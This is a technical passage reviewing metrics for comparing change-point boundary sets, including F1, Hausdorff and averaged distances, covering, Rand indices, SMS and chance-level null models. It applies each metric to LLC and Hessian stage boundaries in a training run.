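F1 with a tolerance is still standard, but the tolerance varies. *SCAN* (2026), which introduces a new detection method, reports F1 and covering with a tolerance of 10 points in its simulations. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026), which also introduces a new method, reuses van den Burg and Williams's data and F1 formulas. *TSB-SEG* (Chavelli, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 algorithms on 592 series and sets the tolerance at 1% of each series' length. The series have between 240 and 56,251 points, so the tolerance ranges from about 2 points to more than 500. F1 values from different papers therefore can't be compared directly, even when the formula is identical.

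How researchers choose a method's settings also has a large effect on F1. Besbes and colleagues report results for the default settings, the single setting with the best average F1, and the best setting for each series. One kernel-based method scores 0.618, 0.728 and 0.835 respectively. Choosing the best setting for each series requires knowing the answers, so the last figure is an upper limit. Tuning the smoothing of an LLC curve against another detector's boundaries would inflate F1 in the same way.

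Besbes and colleagues give upper limits for binary segmentation of 1.000 for precision and 1.000 for recall, but only 0.809 for F1. The F1 limit can be lower because they maximised each score separately. Settings that report very few changes can give perfect precision, and settings that report a great many can give perfect recall. Precision and recall can be meaningfully combined only if they come from the same list of detected changes.

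Besbes and colleagues also combined four methods by voting, keeping a change only if enough methods reported it within five points of each other. Raising the required number of votes from one to four increased precision from 0.582 to 0.940 and reduced recall from 0.888 to 0.661. F1 peaked at 0.784 with three votes, compared with 0.740 for the best single method after tuning. Voting could produce a stricter reference for training runs than the union does, since one noisy detector couldn't add a boundary alone.

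Chavelli and colleagues kept F1 but made a symmetric form of covering their main score for boundaries. They object that F1 is discontinuous. When a series has a single change, moving the detection by one point can take F1 from 1 to 0. They therefore added a Gaussian F1, which gives a pair of boundaries partial credit that falls with distance along a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is 10,000 steps, the regression run's pair at 120,000 and 126,000 earns 0.84 of a match and its pair at 20,000 and 1,000 earns 0.16. Using these credits in place of m gives an F1 of 0.33. With a standard deviation of 20,000 steps, F1 is 0.53. The score no longer jumps at 19,000 steps, but it still depends heavily on the chosen width.

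## Hausdorff distance and average distances

A score can also use the distances between boundaries directly, so that nobody has to choose a tolerance or a width. It starts from the distance between one boundary and a whole set, which is the gap to the nearest boundary in that set:

d(a, B) = smallest |a − b| over all b in B

The directed distance from A to B is the largest of these gaps:

h(A, B) = largest d(a, B) over all a in A

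The directed distance from B to A usually has a different value. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two:

H(A, B) = max(h(A, B), h(B, A))

For the regression run, the gaps are:

| Boundary | Gap in steps | Gap as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LLC, 1,000 | 19,000 | 20 |
| LLC, 40,000 | 20,000 | 2 |
| LLC, 126,000 | 6,000 | 1.05 |
| LLC, 320,000 | 200,000 | 2.67 |
| Hessian, 20,000 | 19,000 | 2 |
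| Hessian, 120,000 | 6,000 | 1.05 |

The directed distance is 200,000 steps from the LLC set to the Hessian set and 19,000 steps in the other direction, so the Hausdorff distance is 200,000 steps. It comes entirely from the LLC boundary at step 320,000, whose nearest Hessian boundary is at step 120,000.

Both directed distances are worth reporting, because one alone can be misleading. For example, *Optimal nonparametric change point detection and localization* (2019) points out that the distance from the true changes to the detected ones is zero for a method that marks every point. *SNSeg* (2024), which describes a software package for finding changes, uses the distance from detected changes to true ones to measure over-segmentation and the reverse to measure under-segmentation. With the LLC set as the reference, the Hessian's over-segmentation error is 19,000 steps and its under-segmentation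 error is 200,000 steps.

When gaps are measured as ratios, the largest is a factor of 20, between the LLC boundary at step 1,000 and the Hessian boundary at step 20,000. The boundary at step 320,000 is off by a factor of only 2.67. This version of the Hausdorff distance can be computed by taking the distance between the logarithms of the steps and exponentiating the result. Switching from steps to ratios therefore moves the detectors' largest disagreement from the end of training to the beginning, so analysts should choose the axis, like the tolerance, before making the comparison.

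### How far off the misses are

At a tolerance of ±10,000 steps, the LLC boundary at 320,000 is a miss. It would also be a miss at 140,000, and F1 would still be 1/3, but the Hausdorff distance would drop from 200,000 to 20,000. A near miss might come from smoothing or noise, whereas a gap of 200,000 steps, or 40% of the run, means the Hessian curves have no turn near that boundary.

A tolerance also hides differences in how closely boundaries match. *Toward Interpretable Evaluation Measures for Time Series Segmentation* (Chavelli, Boniol and Thomazo, 2025) gives an example of two segmentations that both have an F1 of 1, although one contains a longer error. In the regression run, a tolerance of 20,000 steps gives full credit to both a pair 6,000 steps apart and a pair 19,000 steps apart.

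The Hausdorff distance is the smallest tolerance at which every boundary in either set has a neighbour in the other. It doesn't use the one-to-one rule, so several boundaries can share a neighbour. For example, detections at 148, 150 and 152 around a single true change at 150 give a Hausdorff distance of only 2 but an F1 of 0.5.

### One stray boundary sets the whole score

Van den Burg and Williams considered the Hausdorff distance for their benchmark and rejected it. They argue that, because it is a maximum, it can obscure the true performance of methods with many false positives. Once a method has one false alarm far from any true change, further false alarms closer to a true change don't increase the distance, so a method with one large error can get the same score as a method with twenty errors.

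The regression run has the same problem with a missed boundary. Without the LLC boundary at 320,000, the Hausdorff distance would be 20,000 steps, a tenth of its actual value. Moving that boundary 10,000 steps later would add 10,000 to the distance, but small shifts in the other five boundaries would change nothing as long as 120,000 stayed in place. The boundary at 320,000 is also the least certain in the LLC set. Using ratios doesn't help much, because the result then depends on the boundary at 1,000, whose position is uncertain too.

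Evenly spaced boundaries do surprisingly well on this measure. The list of 25 boundaries, one every 20,000 steps, has a Hausdorff distance of 170,000 steps from the LLC set, smaller than the Hessian set's 200,000.

The maximum is more useful when the number of boundaries is right and the errors are small. *Optimal detection of general moment changes* (2026) tests a new method on simulated series of 1,200 points with two changes each. The method found the correct number of changes in all 100 repetitions of each setting, with a mean Hausdorff distance of 1.82 points in one setting and 1.00 in the other. The distance is easy to interpret here because no detected change can be off by more than the distance for that repetition. The paper also reports how often each method found too few or too many changes, which can't be determined from the distance alone.

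### Averaging the distances

Replacing the maximum with an average lets every boundary count. From the LLC set to the Hessian set, the average gap is

(19,000 + 20,000 + 6,000 + 200,000) / 4 = 61,250 steps

and from the Hessian set to the LLC set it is

(19,000 + 6,000) / 2 = 12,500 steps

The corresponding geometric means of the ratios are 3.25 and 1.45. On either axis, Hessian boundaries are on average much closer to the nearest LLC boundary than LLC boundaries are to the nearest Hessian boundary, as one would expect if the Hessian misses some changes.

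There are several ways to combine the two directions into one number. James, Menzies and colleagues (2019), in *Novel semi-metrics for multivariate change point analysis and anomaly detection*, review three existing "modified Hausdorff" distances. MH1 takes the larger of the two averages, MH2 adds up all the gaps, and MH3 divides that sum by the total number of boundaries. James and colleagues then propose a new family, MJ, with an adjustable power p:

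MJp = [ Σ d(a, B)^p / (2nA) + Σ d(b, A)^p / (2nB) ]^(1/p)

For p = 1, MJp is the mean of the two directed averages, here (61,250 + 12,500)/2 = 36,875 steps. A larger p gives more weight to the largest gaps, and MJp approaches the Hausdorff distance as p goes to infinity.

MJ1 gives each set half the weight, however many boundaries it has. MH3 gives each boundary the same weight, so the longer LLC list has twice as much influence as the Hessian list. MH1 discards the smaller average, so some boundaries can move without changing the score.

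James and colleagues also compare their distances with the Wasserstein distance. This gives each set a total weight of 1, divided equally among its boundaries, and measures the least average distance that the weight must travel to turn one set into the other. The following table shows how each distance responds to the boundary at 320,000:

| Distance | All boundaries (steps) | Without 320,000 (steps) |
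|---|---|---|
| Hausdorff | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Wasserstein | 61,250 | 25,000 |
| MH1 | 61,250 | 15,000 |
| MH3 | 45,000 | 14,000 |
| MJ2 | 72,100 | 15,200 |
| MJ1 | 36,875 | 13,750 |
| MJ0.5 | 23,800 | 12,800 |

The Wasserstein distance in the last column is larger than the Hausdorff distance because the lists have unequal lengths. Each of the three LLC boundaries has a weight of 1/3 and each of the two Hessian boundaries has a weight of 1/2, so a sixth of the total weight has to move from 40,000 to 120,000, even though 20,000 is much closer.

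The Wasserstein distance can also fail to reflect a large overlap. In an example from James and colleagues, one set contains every whole number from 0 to 999 and the other every whole number from 1 to 1000. The sets share 999 of their 1000 members, but their Hausdorff and Wasserstein distances are both 1, the same as for {0, 999} and {1, 1000}, which share no members. MJ1 is 0.001 for the first pair of sets and 1 for the second.

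To test how well the distances group similar lists, James and colleagues simulated three collections of ten lists of change points. Each collection had a group of five similar lists, a group of three, and two lists unlike any others. One collection had no outliers, one had moderate outliers and one had extreme outliers. A clustering algorithm recovered the right groups in all three collections with MJ0.5, MJ1 and MJ2. It succeeded with the Hausdorff distance only when there were no outliers, and never with the Wasserstein distance. This is good evidence for averaging, but weak evidence for preferring MJ to the older averages, since MH1 and MH3 also gave the right groups every time.

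Averaging also helps less when the lists are short. The boundary at 320,000 alone contributes 25,000 of the 36,875 steps in MJ1, about two thirds. The evenly spaced list still scores better than the Hessian list, with an MJ1 of about 31,900, so an average distance can be called small only after comparing it with what random boundaries would give.

Another way to limit the effect of a stray boundary is to add a fixed penalty for it. *Detecting Possibly Frequent Change-points* (2020) pairs boundaries one-to-one so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, divides that total by the length of the series, and adds the difference in the number of boundaries. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) uses a similar distance, with a penalty of 1 for each missing or extra change. The 2020 formula gives 2 + 25,000/500,000 = 2.05 for the regression run, nearly all of it from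 the difference between four boundaries and two. The score would be the same if the boundary at 320,000 were at 140,000, because the penalty ignores how far off an unmatched boundary is.

### What is lost without the triangle inequality

The Hausdorff distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from S to R is never more than the distance from S to T plus the distance from T to R. If two detectors are close to a third, they must be fairly close to each other. MH1, MH2, MH3 and the MJ distances are only semi-metrics. They are symmetric and are zero only for identical sets, but they can violate the triangle inequality.

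James and colleagues prove that the violation of the triangle inequality can be arbitrarily large, using sets with clustered members. In a training-run example, S = {20,000; 120,000}, R = {120,000}, and T contains both boundaries of S plus eight more within 500 steps of 120,000. Under MJ1, S and T are at most 200 steps apart, because the extra boundaries all lie close to one in S. T and R are at most 5,200 steps apart, because only one of T's ten boundaries is far from 120,000. But S and R are 25,000 steps apart, more than four times the sum of the other two distances.

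Bunching like this can easily happen if a detector reports several neighbouring checkpoints from one plateau. Merging them first removes this particular cause.

In the three simulations, MJ1 violated the triangle inequality in 4%, 10% and 14.2% of the triples of lists. In those triples, the direct distance averaged between 1.13 and 1.86 times the sum of the other two. MJ0.5 is less sensitive to outliers but violated the inequality in about half of all triples, and with extreme outliers the average ratio was 8.63. Raising p to 7 reduced violations to below 5% even with extreme outliers, but the resulting groups were wrong. James and colleagues regard MJ1 and MJ2 as the best compromises.

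This matters when a researcher groups many detectors or seeds by distance, or infers that two of them agree because both agree with a third. It doesn't affect a comparison of just two boundary sets. A researcher can check whether the problem is serious in a given collection by computing every pairwise distance and counting the failed triples, as James and colleagues did.

### Empty lists

If one set is empty, its boundaries have no gaps to measure and the other set's boundaries have no nearest neighbour. Software and papers handle this differently:

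- **Infinity.** *Optimal nonparametric change point detection and localization* uses this value when a method detects nothing. skchange's *hausdorff_metric*, a Python function, does the same if exactly one list is empty, unless the user sets a cap, and returns 0 if both are.
- **The largest true change point.** *Detecting Multiple Change Points in Distributional Sequences Derived from Structural Health Monitoring* (2023) uses this for an empty estimate, which would give 320,000 against the LLC set.
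- **The distance to the ends of the series.** HDCD's *hausdorff* (2024), a function for the R programming language, compares the non-empty list with the first and last points. For the LLC set, this gives 180,000, the distance from 320,000 to the end of the run.
- **Extra boundaries at both ends.** Kim, Lee and Lin (2024), in *Bayesian optimal change point detection in high-dimensions*, add the first and last points to both lists, which also gives 180,000.

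Under HDCD's rule, an empty list scores better than the Hessian list, which stays at 200,000. Under the rule of Kim and colleagues, the two tie, because the boundary at 320,000 is now closer to the shared end of the run than to any Hessian boundary. Setting the distance to infinity for an empty list avoids rewarding it, but makes the mean over several runs infinite if even one list is empty. It is safer to report the number of empty lists separately and average only over the others.

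### The end of the series counted as a boundary

A comparison can also include shared endpoints by accident. In the documentation for ruptures, a widely used Python package for change-point detection, the page *Hausdorff metric (hausdorff)* compares the lists {100, 200, 500} and {105, 115, 350, 400, 500}. The 500 at the end of each list is the length of the series. If it counts as a boundary, the detection at 400 is 100 away from it, and the Hausdorff distance is 150, because 350 is 150 away from both 200 and 500. Without it, the nearest boundary to 400 in the other list is at 200, so the Hausdorff distance is 200.

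The source code of ruptures removes the last entry of each list before computing the distance, so it returns 200. Passing the same lists to another package can give a different result, because ruptures detectors end every list with the number of samples by design, according to its *general info* page. The Python package aeon has a function, *hausdorff_error*, that also accepts lists of change points, but its documentation mentions no such removal. If the user doesn't remove the endpoint first, the same example gives 150. Some detectors include both ends of the series in their output, such as one described in sktime's documentation.

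A shared endpoint cannot increase the Hausdorff distance, because it has a gap of zero and gives every other boundary another possible neighbour. In the regression run, including the end lowers the distance from 200,000 to 180,000 steps. Shared endpoints distort averages more, because the zero gaps are averaged in too. When both lists include both endpoints, the average gap falls from 61,250 to 34,500 steps in one direction and from 12,500 to 6,250 in the other.

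Including the endpoints is harmless if the two lists agree closely. *Consistent change-point detection with kernels* (2016) proves that the endpoints don't change the distance if the distance without them is less than half the length of the shortest segment in either list. An endpoint is then too far from any boundary to be its nearest neighbour. The shortest stage in the regression run lasts 1,000 steps, so the distance between the two lists would have to be less than 500 steps. Training runs with a short first stage will rarely meet this condition, so the endpoints should be removed from both lists before computing any distance.

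## Overlap between the stages themselves

A list of boundaries divides the run into stages, so a score can compare the stages instead of the boundaries. Such scores need no tolerance, and they account for how long each stage lasts.

The Jaccard index, also called intersection over union, measures how well two stages S and R overlap:

J(S, R) = number of steps in both S and R / number of steps in at least one of them

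It is 1 for identical stages and 0 for stages with no steps in common. Covering extends this to a whole run. Each stage in one division gets its highest Jaccard index with any stage in the other, and covering averages these values, weighted by stage length. For a run of T steps, the covering of division G by division H is

C(G, H) = (1/T) × Σ |S| × (largest J(S, R) over all R in H), summed over all stages S in G

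Van den Burg and Williams took the covering metric from image segmentation, where Arbelaez and colleagues had used it in 2010 to compare two ways of dividing a photograph into regions. Here, it compares stages made up of training steps instead of regions made up of pixels.

The following table shows the calculation for the LLC stages (set A), covered by the Hessian stages (set B):

| LLC stage (steps) | Share of run | Best-fitting Hessian stage | Jaccard index |
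|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 0.2% | 0 to 20,000 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 to 40,000 | 7.8% | 0 to 20,000 | 0.48 |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | 17.2% | 20,000 to 120,000 | 0.75 |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | 38.8% | 120,000 to 500,000 | 0.51 |
| 320,000 to 500,000 | 36.0% | 120,000 to 500,000 | 0.47 |

The weighted average is 0.54. In the other direction, the three Hessian stages have best Jaccard indices of 0.48, 0.75 and 0.51, which average to 0.56.

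These scores are less impressive when compared with the score for finding no boundaries. Treating the whole run as one stage gives a covering score of 0.32 against the LLC stages, which is the sum of their squared shares of the run. Against the Hessian stages it gives 0.62, because one of them takes up 76% of the run. So if the Hessian set is the reference, an empty list of boundaries scores higher than the LLC list, which scores 0.56. The no-change method's covering score of 0.566 on the benchmark has the same explanation.

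When there are several reference annotations, van den Burg and Williams compute the covering of each annotator's division separately and average the results, whereas their F1 merges the annotations. The median annotator scored about 0.8 this way against the other four, slightly less than on F1. The choice of score also changed which method won in one comparison. On the four series with several variables, a Bayesian method called BOCPD had the highest F1 with default settings, at 0.610, while its variant BOCPDMS scored only 0.426. On covering, BOCPDMS led by 0.512 to 0.455.

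### Long stages dominate

The last two LLC stages make up three quarters of the run and contribute 0.37 of the 0.54 total. The first stage lasts 0.2% of the run, so it barely affects the score. A detector that found every LLC boundary except step 1,000 would still cover the LLC stages with a score of 0.996. Missing only step 320,000 would reduce the score to 0.63.

This is awkward because the first stage has a clear change in behaviour and the last has no known change. The score also depends heavily on the unreliable boundary at step 320,000. If the LLC set didn't include it, the covering by the Hessian stages would rise from 0.54 to 0.90.

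Measuring stage lengths on a logarithmic axis gives early training more weight, and it matches the axis on which Hoogland and colleagues computed the LLC slopes. The logarithm of zero is undefined, though, so someone has to decide where the axis starts:

| | Ordinary steps | Log steps, from step 1 | Log steps, from step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first LLC stage | 0.2% | 53% | 27% |
| LLC stages covered by Hessian stages | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
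| Hessian stages covered by LLC stages | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| LLC stages covered by one undivided run | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

With the axis starting at step 1, missing the boundary at step 1,000 lowers covering by 0.37 and missing the one at step 320,000 lowers it by 0.05, almost the reverse of what happens in ordinary steps. But the ten-fold increase from step 1 to step 10 counts as much as the one from 50,000 to 500,000. Pairing boundaries by ratio doesn't have this problem, because the ratio of two steps doesn't depend on where the axis starts. For covering, it makes sense to start the axis at the first checkpoint where the detector could have found a boundary, and to report the result in ordinary steps as well.

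### Extra boundaries and two-way covering

Covering uses only the best-fitting piece of each stage, so extra boundaries elsewhere may not lower it. Suppose a detector finds all four LLC boundaries and adds one at 410,000, halfway through the last stage. The covering of the LLC stages drops from 1 to 0.82. Eight more boundaries, every 10,000 steps from 420,000 to 490,000, leave it at 0.82, because the piece from 320,000 to 410,000 is still intact.

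In *TSB-SEG*, the November 2026 benchmark, Chavelli and colleagues respond with bidirectional covering, or BiC, the harmonic mean of the two directions:

BiC(G, H) = 2 × C(G, H) × C(H, G) / (C(G, H) + C(H, G))

In the example, the eight useless boundaries reduce the reverse covering from 0.82 to 0.74 and BiC from 0.82 to 0.78, which is still a mild penalty. F1 falls much further, from 0.89 to 0.47, because it counts every false alarm equally, whereas covering gives short pieces little weight in either direction.

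When extra boundaries cut a true stage into pieces, the two directions give different scores only if the pieces are unequal. If the pieces have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the stage's score is the largest share in one direction and the sum of the squared shares in the other. For k equal pieces, both are 1/k. The difference is largest when one piece keeps half the stage and the rest is cut very finely, which gives scores of 0.5 and about 0.25.

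One-way covering is largely insensitive to over-segmentation, as Chavelli and colleagues describe it, only if most true stages keep one large piece. The 25 evenly spaced boundaries, which did well on F1 and the Hausdorff distance, have a one-way covering of just 0.16 on the LLC stages and a BiC of 0.15. An extreme case in the benchmark is EAgglo, a method that starts with every observation as its own segment and merges neighbours. On three datasets it returned a hundred or more changes for each true one, and its BiC was between 0.004 and 0.022. Its one-way covering would also be low, at most about 0.06 to 0.15, because one-way covering can't exceed the square root of the reverse covering when extra boundaries only subdivide true stages.

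As expected, using BiC did not change the top of the benchmark's ranking. Over 438,176 runs of the methods, one-way covering had a correlation of 0.99 with BiC and 0.57 with F1. The same five methods led under all four boundary scores (F1, Gaussian F1, covering and BiC), whether they estimated the number of changes or were given it, although lower ranks can swap between scores.

How the results are summarised had more effect on which method came first. ClaSP, which looks for the split where a classifier can best tell the two sides apart, had the highest mean BiC at 0.70 when methods had to estimate the number of changes. Three methods that penalise each extra boundary scored slightly lower, at 0.68 to 0.69, but had better average ranks. ClaSP won outright on 18% of the series, more than any other method, but finished in the bottom half on 39%. All these figures use the settings with the best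 mean score on each dataset, so they are optimistic.

Two other results show the limits of BiC. AMOC, which reports at most one change, scored 0.72 on a collection of machine recordings with one or two changes each. Its Gaussian F1 was only 0.12, so the stages overlapped well even though most of the boundaries were in the wrong places. On a set of nine very long recordings, a sliding-window method scored 0.54 when it reported about three times the true number of changes and 0.47 when given the true number. With the extra boundaries, the method found twice as many true changes, which raised covering in both directions. A detector can still get a higher BiC by reporting too many changes if its boundaries are poorly placed.

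### Counting pairs of steps

The Rand index compares two divisions by looking at every pair of steps. The divisions agree on a pair if both put the two steps in the same stage or both put them in different stages:

RI = (pairs together in both + pairs apart in both) / all pairs

For the LLC and Hessian stages, 31% of pairs are in the same stage in both divisions and 37% are in different stages in both, so the Rand index is 0.68. The 25 evenly spaced boundaries score higher, at 0.72. When two divisions both have many stages, most pairs are in different stages in both, so the index is high whether or not the boundaries are related. Van den Burg and Williams chose covering over the Rand index partly because the Rand index gives good and bad divisions similar scores.

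Some papers print an incomplete formula for the Rand index. *Online Neural Networks for Change-Point Detection* (Hushchyn, Arzymatov and Derkach, 2020) counts only the pairs that are together in both divisions. With this formula, the LLC stages score 0.32 against themselves, when a perfect match should score 1. The October 2025 critique by Chavelli and colleagues describes the index correctly in words but prints the same formula, although its experiments use a standard software library for the adjusted version. Scoring a list against itself is a quick way to catch this kind of error.

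The adjusted Rand index (ARI) subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

It is 1 for identical divisions, averages 0 under its own model of chance, and can be negative. The expected Rand index for the LLC and Hessian stages is 0.46, which gives an ARI of 0.42. Here is how the stage-based scores rate three lists against the LLC set:

| Score | Hessian, 2 boundaries | Empty list | Evenly spaced, 25 boundaries |
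|---|---|---|---|
| Covering of LLC stages | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| BiC | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Rand index | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

ARI is the only one of the four that gives an empty list a score of zero. It also scores the evenly spaced list well below the Hessian, but still above zero.

### What the adjustment assumes

The expected value assumes that both divisions keep their stage sizes and that every way of assigning steps to stages of those sizes is equally likely. If P and Q are the shares of pairs of steps that each division puts in the same stage, the chance that both divisions put a given pair in the same stage is then P × Q.

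Shuffling is reasonable for clustering customers or documents, which have no order. But training stages are unbroken blocks of time, and shuffling the steps scatters each stage across the whole run in thousands of fragments, which no boundary detector could produce. Two real divisions will group neighbouring steps together almost everywhere, even if their boundaries are unrelated, so the model underestimates chance agreement.

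Two unrelated boundaries can get an average ARI of 1/3 instead of 0. This happens when one division has a single boundary at the midpoint of the run and the other has a single boundary placed at random. If the random boundary lies a fraction x of the run from the nearer end, the ARI is 4x², which averages to 1/3 over all positions.

An ARI of 0.42 between the LLC and Hessian stages is therefore weak evidence of a connection. Judging it properly requires comparing it with the scores from a null model that keeps stages contiguous.

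### The October 2025 critique

In *Toward Interpretable Evaluation Measures for Time Series Segmentation*, Chavelli and colleagues criticise F1, covering and ARI. They focus mainly on methods that label segments as well as find boundaries. In a recording of someone walking, running and walking again, such a method should give the first and last segments the same label. Most lists of training stages have no recurring labels, but a hidden Markov model like the one Hu and colleagues fitted to training runs could return to an earlier state.

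They propose four properties for a good measure, as guidelines rather than strict axioms. Longer errors should lower the score more. The position and type of an error should also affect the score. The result should be interpretable, so that a researcher can tell what went wrong.

For each existing score, they construct two predictions that get the same value although one is clearly better. In the F1 example, both predictions score perfectly even though their errors differ in length. Covering also gives the same score to two predictions of very different quality, because it ignores everything outside the best-fitting piece. ARI can't distinguish a slightly late boundary from an equally long error in the middle of a segment, because it depends only on how many steps each pair of labels shares, not on where those steps are.

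To describe errors more precisely, they first match predicted labels to true labels so that the total overlap is as large as possible. An error block is then an unbroken stretch with one wrong predicted label. There are four types:

- **Delay:** the block lies in one true state and borders a correctly labelled stretch with the same predicted label, as when a boundary is early or late.
- **Isolation:** the block lies in the middle of one true state.
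- **Transition:** the block spans two true states.
- **Missing:** the block spans three or more true states.

#### A weighted Rand index

The first proposed measure, WARI, is an ARI that gives each time step the weight

w = 1 + αd

where d is the distance to the nearest true change and α is 0.1 by default. Errors far from a boundary therefore cost more. With α = 0, WARI is the same as ARI.

The default α doesn't carry over well to training runs, because d depends on the unit of time. The end of the regression run is 180,000 steps after the last LLC boundary. Its weight is 18,001 if d is measured in single steps, but 4.6 if d is measured in checkpoint intervals of 5,000 steps. For the Hessian stages against the LLC stages, WARI is about 0.25 with single steps and about 0.35 with 5,000-step intervals. Dividing d by the length of the run would remove this dependence, though α would then need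 a new default. WARI also keeps ARI's assumption about chance, since it changes the weights but not the shuffling.

#### A score for each type of error

The second measure, the State Matching Score (SMS), adds up a penalty for every error block and divides by the length of the series N:

SMS = 1 − (total penalty) / N

For a block of length l, the penalty is

- l × (1 + 0.1) for a delay
- l × (1 + 0.8d) for an isolated error and l × (1 + 0.3d) for a transition, where d is twice the distance to the nearest true change, divided by N
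- l × (1 + 0.5 × (1 − 1.5/k)) for a missing error that spans k true states

The numbers 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5 are default weights that users can change. If all four are zero, SMS is the share of time with the correct label.

The best matching for the regression run pairs the three Hessian stages with the second, third and fourth LLC stages. This labels 293,000 of the 500,000 steps correctly, and the SMS is 0.54. The breakdown of errors by type, which is the main attraction of SMS, is misleading here. It counts all the errors as delays, including the whole stage from 320,000 to 500,000. Most people would call that a missed boundary, because the Hessian has no boundary near 320,000, but SMS uses the "missing" type only for a block that spans at least three true states.

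The default weights can also work against the goal of penalizing isolated errors more than delays. An isolated error gets a larger penalty than a delay of the same length only if 0.8d is greater than 0.1, which means the error must be more than 1/16 of the series away from the nearest true change. In a segment shorter than an eighth of the series, no isolated error can be that far from a boundary, so every one gets a smaller penalty than a delay of the same length.

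#### How the new measures performed

Chavelli and colleagues tested ARI, WARI and SMS on synthetic examples that varied one property at a time. All three scores fell as errors got longer. When an error of fixed length moved within a segment, ARI stayed the same, while WARI and SMS changed. Only SMS distinguished a delay from a transition of the same length. These tests confirm that the scores behave as their formulas imply, but can't show that the penalties match what a researcher cares about.

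They also used the scores to evaluate six segmentation methods on five real datasets. In a comparison of two methods on one motion-capture recording, ARI was slightly better for the method with obvious isolated errors, while WARI and SMS were better for the method whose errors were mostly delays and transitions. Overall, the methods ranked much the same whichever score was used, except with SMS on series with a single variable.

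Across 100 random draws of all four SMS weights, the scores had an average standard deviation of only 0.03. Chavelli and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also means that the score depends mostly on the amount of mislabelled time and little on the type of error.

SMS has no correction for chance either, and they acknowledge that it can overvalue very simple predictions. On a dataset with two or three segments per series, one method averaged 0.60 on SMS and 0.16 on ARI. It predicted a single segment for one of those series. They therefore suggest using SMS together with WARI.

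The TSB-SEG benchmark later adopted SMS as its main score for labelled segments, so SMS and BiC can be compared on the same output. Their correlation was 0.79 over 97,076 runs. The two scores were within 0.05 of each other in 41% of runs on series where no state recurred, but in only 23% where states did recur. They differed most on recordings of pumps that kept returning to the same operating states, where a method could find the right boundaries but mislabel the segments. SMS therefore adds less for training stages that never recur, and BiC is simpler to compute and doesn't change when the two lists are swapped.

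## How often randomly placed boundaries match

Whether a score is high depends on what unrelated boundaries would score on the same run. Calculating this requires a null model, which is a rule for generating boundary sets unrelated to the other detector's. The average score under the null model is the chance level.

The simplest null model keeps the reference boundaries fixed and replaces the scored boundaries with the same number of randomly placed ones. It places each one independently, with every training step equally likely.

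### The share of the run within the tolerance

Under this model, a random boundary has a match if it lands within M steps of any reference boundary. The probability of that is the share of the run that the tolerance windows cover, c. For the LLC boundaries at ±10,000 steps, the window around 1,000 runs from the start of training to step 11,000, because it can't extend below zero. The other three windows are 20,000 steps long and none of them overlap, so

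c = (11,000 + 3 × 20,000) / 500,000 = 0.142

The probability that at least one of two random boundaries has a match is 1 − (1 − 0.142)² = 0.26. The Hessian boundaries have exactly one match at this tolerance, so two random boundaries would do at least as well about a quarter of the time.

Two matches require more than two boundaries inside the windows, because the one-to-one rule gives only one match if both land near the same reference boundary. Let eᵢ be the share of the run that lies within M of reference boundary i and of no other. Then

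probability of two matches = c² − (e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + e₄²)

At ±10,000 steps this is 0.020 − 0.005 = 0.015. At ±20,000 steps, the windows around 1,000 and 40,000 overlap slightly, and the four windows together cover 140,000 steps, so c = 0.28. The probability of two matches is 0.078 − 0.020 = 0.058. The Hessian boundaries have two matches at ±20,000, but 0.058 is fair only if someone chose this tolerance before seeing the distances.

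### The formula from event coincidence analysis

Climate researchers use a formula for chance matches that needs only the number of events. Donges, Schleussner and colleagues tested whether epidemics tend to follow floods in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2016). They calculated the share of outbreaks with a flood shortly before them and the share of floods with an outbreak shortly after. With a symmetric window, these shares would be precision and recall without the one-to-one rule.

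Their null model places both kinds of events at random. For a symmetric window, the probability that one scored boundary has a reference boundary within M is

q = 1 − (1 − 2M/T)^nA

where T is the length of the run and nA the number of reference boundaries. The probability that exactly K of the nB scored boundaries have such a neighbour is then binomial:

P(K) = [nB! / (K! (nB − K)!)] × q^K × (1 − q)^(nB − K)

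For four reference boundaries at ±10,000 steps, the formula gives q = 1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.151, and the exact value is 0.142. The two values differ for two reasons, which partly cancel out. The formula allows for some overlap between randomly placed windows, but the actual windows don't overlap, so they would cover 0.16 of the run if they were all complete. The window around step 1,000 is cut short by 9,000 steps at the start of training, which reduces the coverage by 0.018.

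Donges and colleagues derive the formula for many events spaced far apart compared with the window. When they simulated cases outside these conditions, the formula tended to overestimate both the average share of coincidences and its spread. Training runs rarely meet the first condition, because two or four boundaries are too few.

If the reference set is fixed, the formula's largest errors occur when the boundaries are crowded together. The ±10,000-step windows around four reference boundaries at 120,000, 122,000, 124,000 and 126,000 cover only 5% of the run, but the formula gives 0.151. For 25 evenly spaced reference boundaries, whose windows cover the whole run, the formula gives 0.64 instead of 1. Using c in place of q removes this error. The number of scored boundaries that fall inside the windows is then exactly binomial, although the number of one-to-one matches still isn't.

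**The ends of the run** matter less on average. If both sets are random, the exact probability that one boundary matches is 0.149, so cutting off the windows at the ends makes a difference of about 0.002. The effect is larger in the regression run because one of its four reference boundaries is so close to the start.

Measuring time in checkpoints makes the windows slightly wider. *CoinCalc*, a software package for this analysis (Siegmund, Siegmund and Donner, 2016), replaces 2M with 2M + 1 when time is discrete. On a grid of 100 checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps, a tolerance of two checkpoints on either side covers five positions, so q rises to 0.185. The actual share of checkpoints within 10,000 steps of an LLC boundary is 16 out of 100.

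**Minimum stage lengths** break the assumption that boundaries are independent. If a detector never reports a stage shorter than 20,000 steps but finds 24 boundaries, they have to be exactly 20,000 steps apart, and at ±10,000 steps they always match three LLC boundaries. Placing 24 boundaries independently would match 2.3 on average. With only two boundaries, the minimum hardly matters. Requiring all three stages to last at least 20,000 steps lowers the probability of at least one match with the LLC set from 0.26 to 0.25. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) deals with a similar restriction, that labelled stretches of text can't overlap, and notes that chance agreement is considerably simpler to estimate when overlap is allowed.

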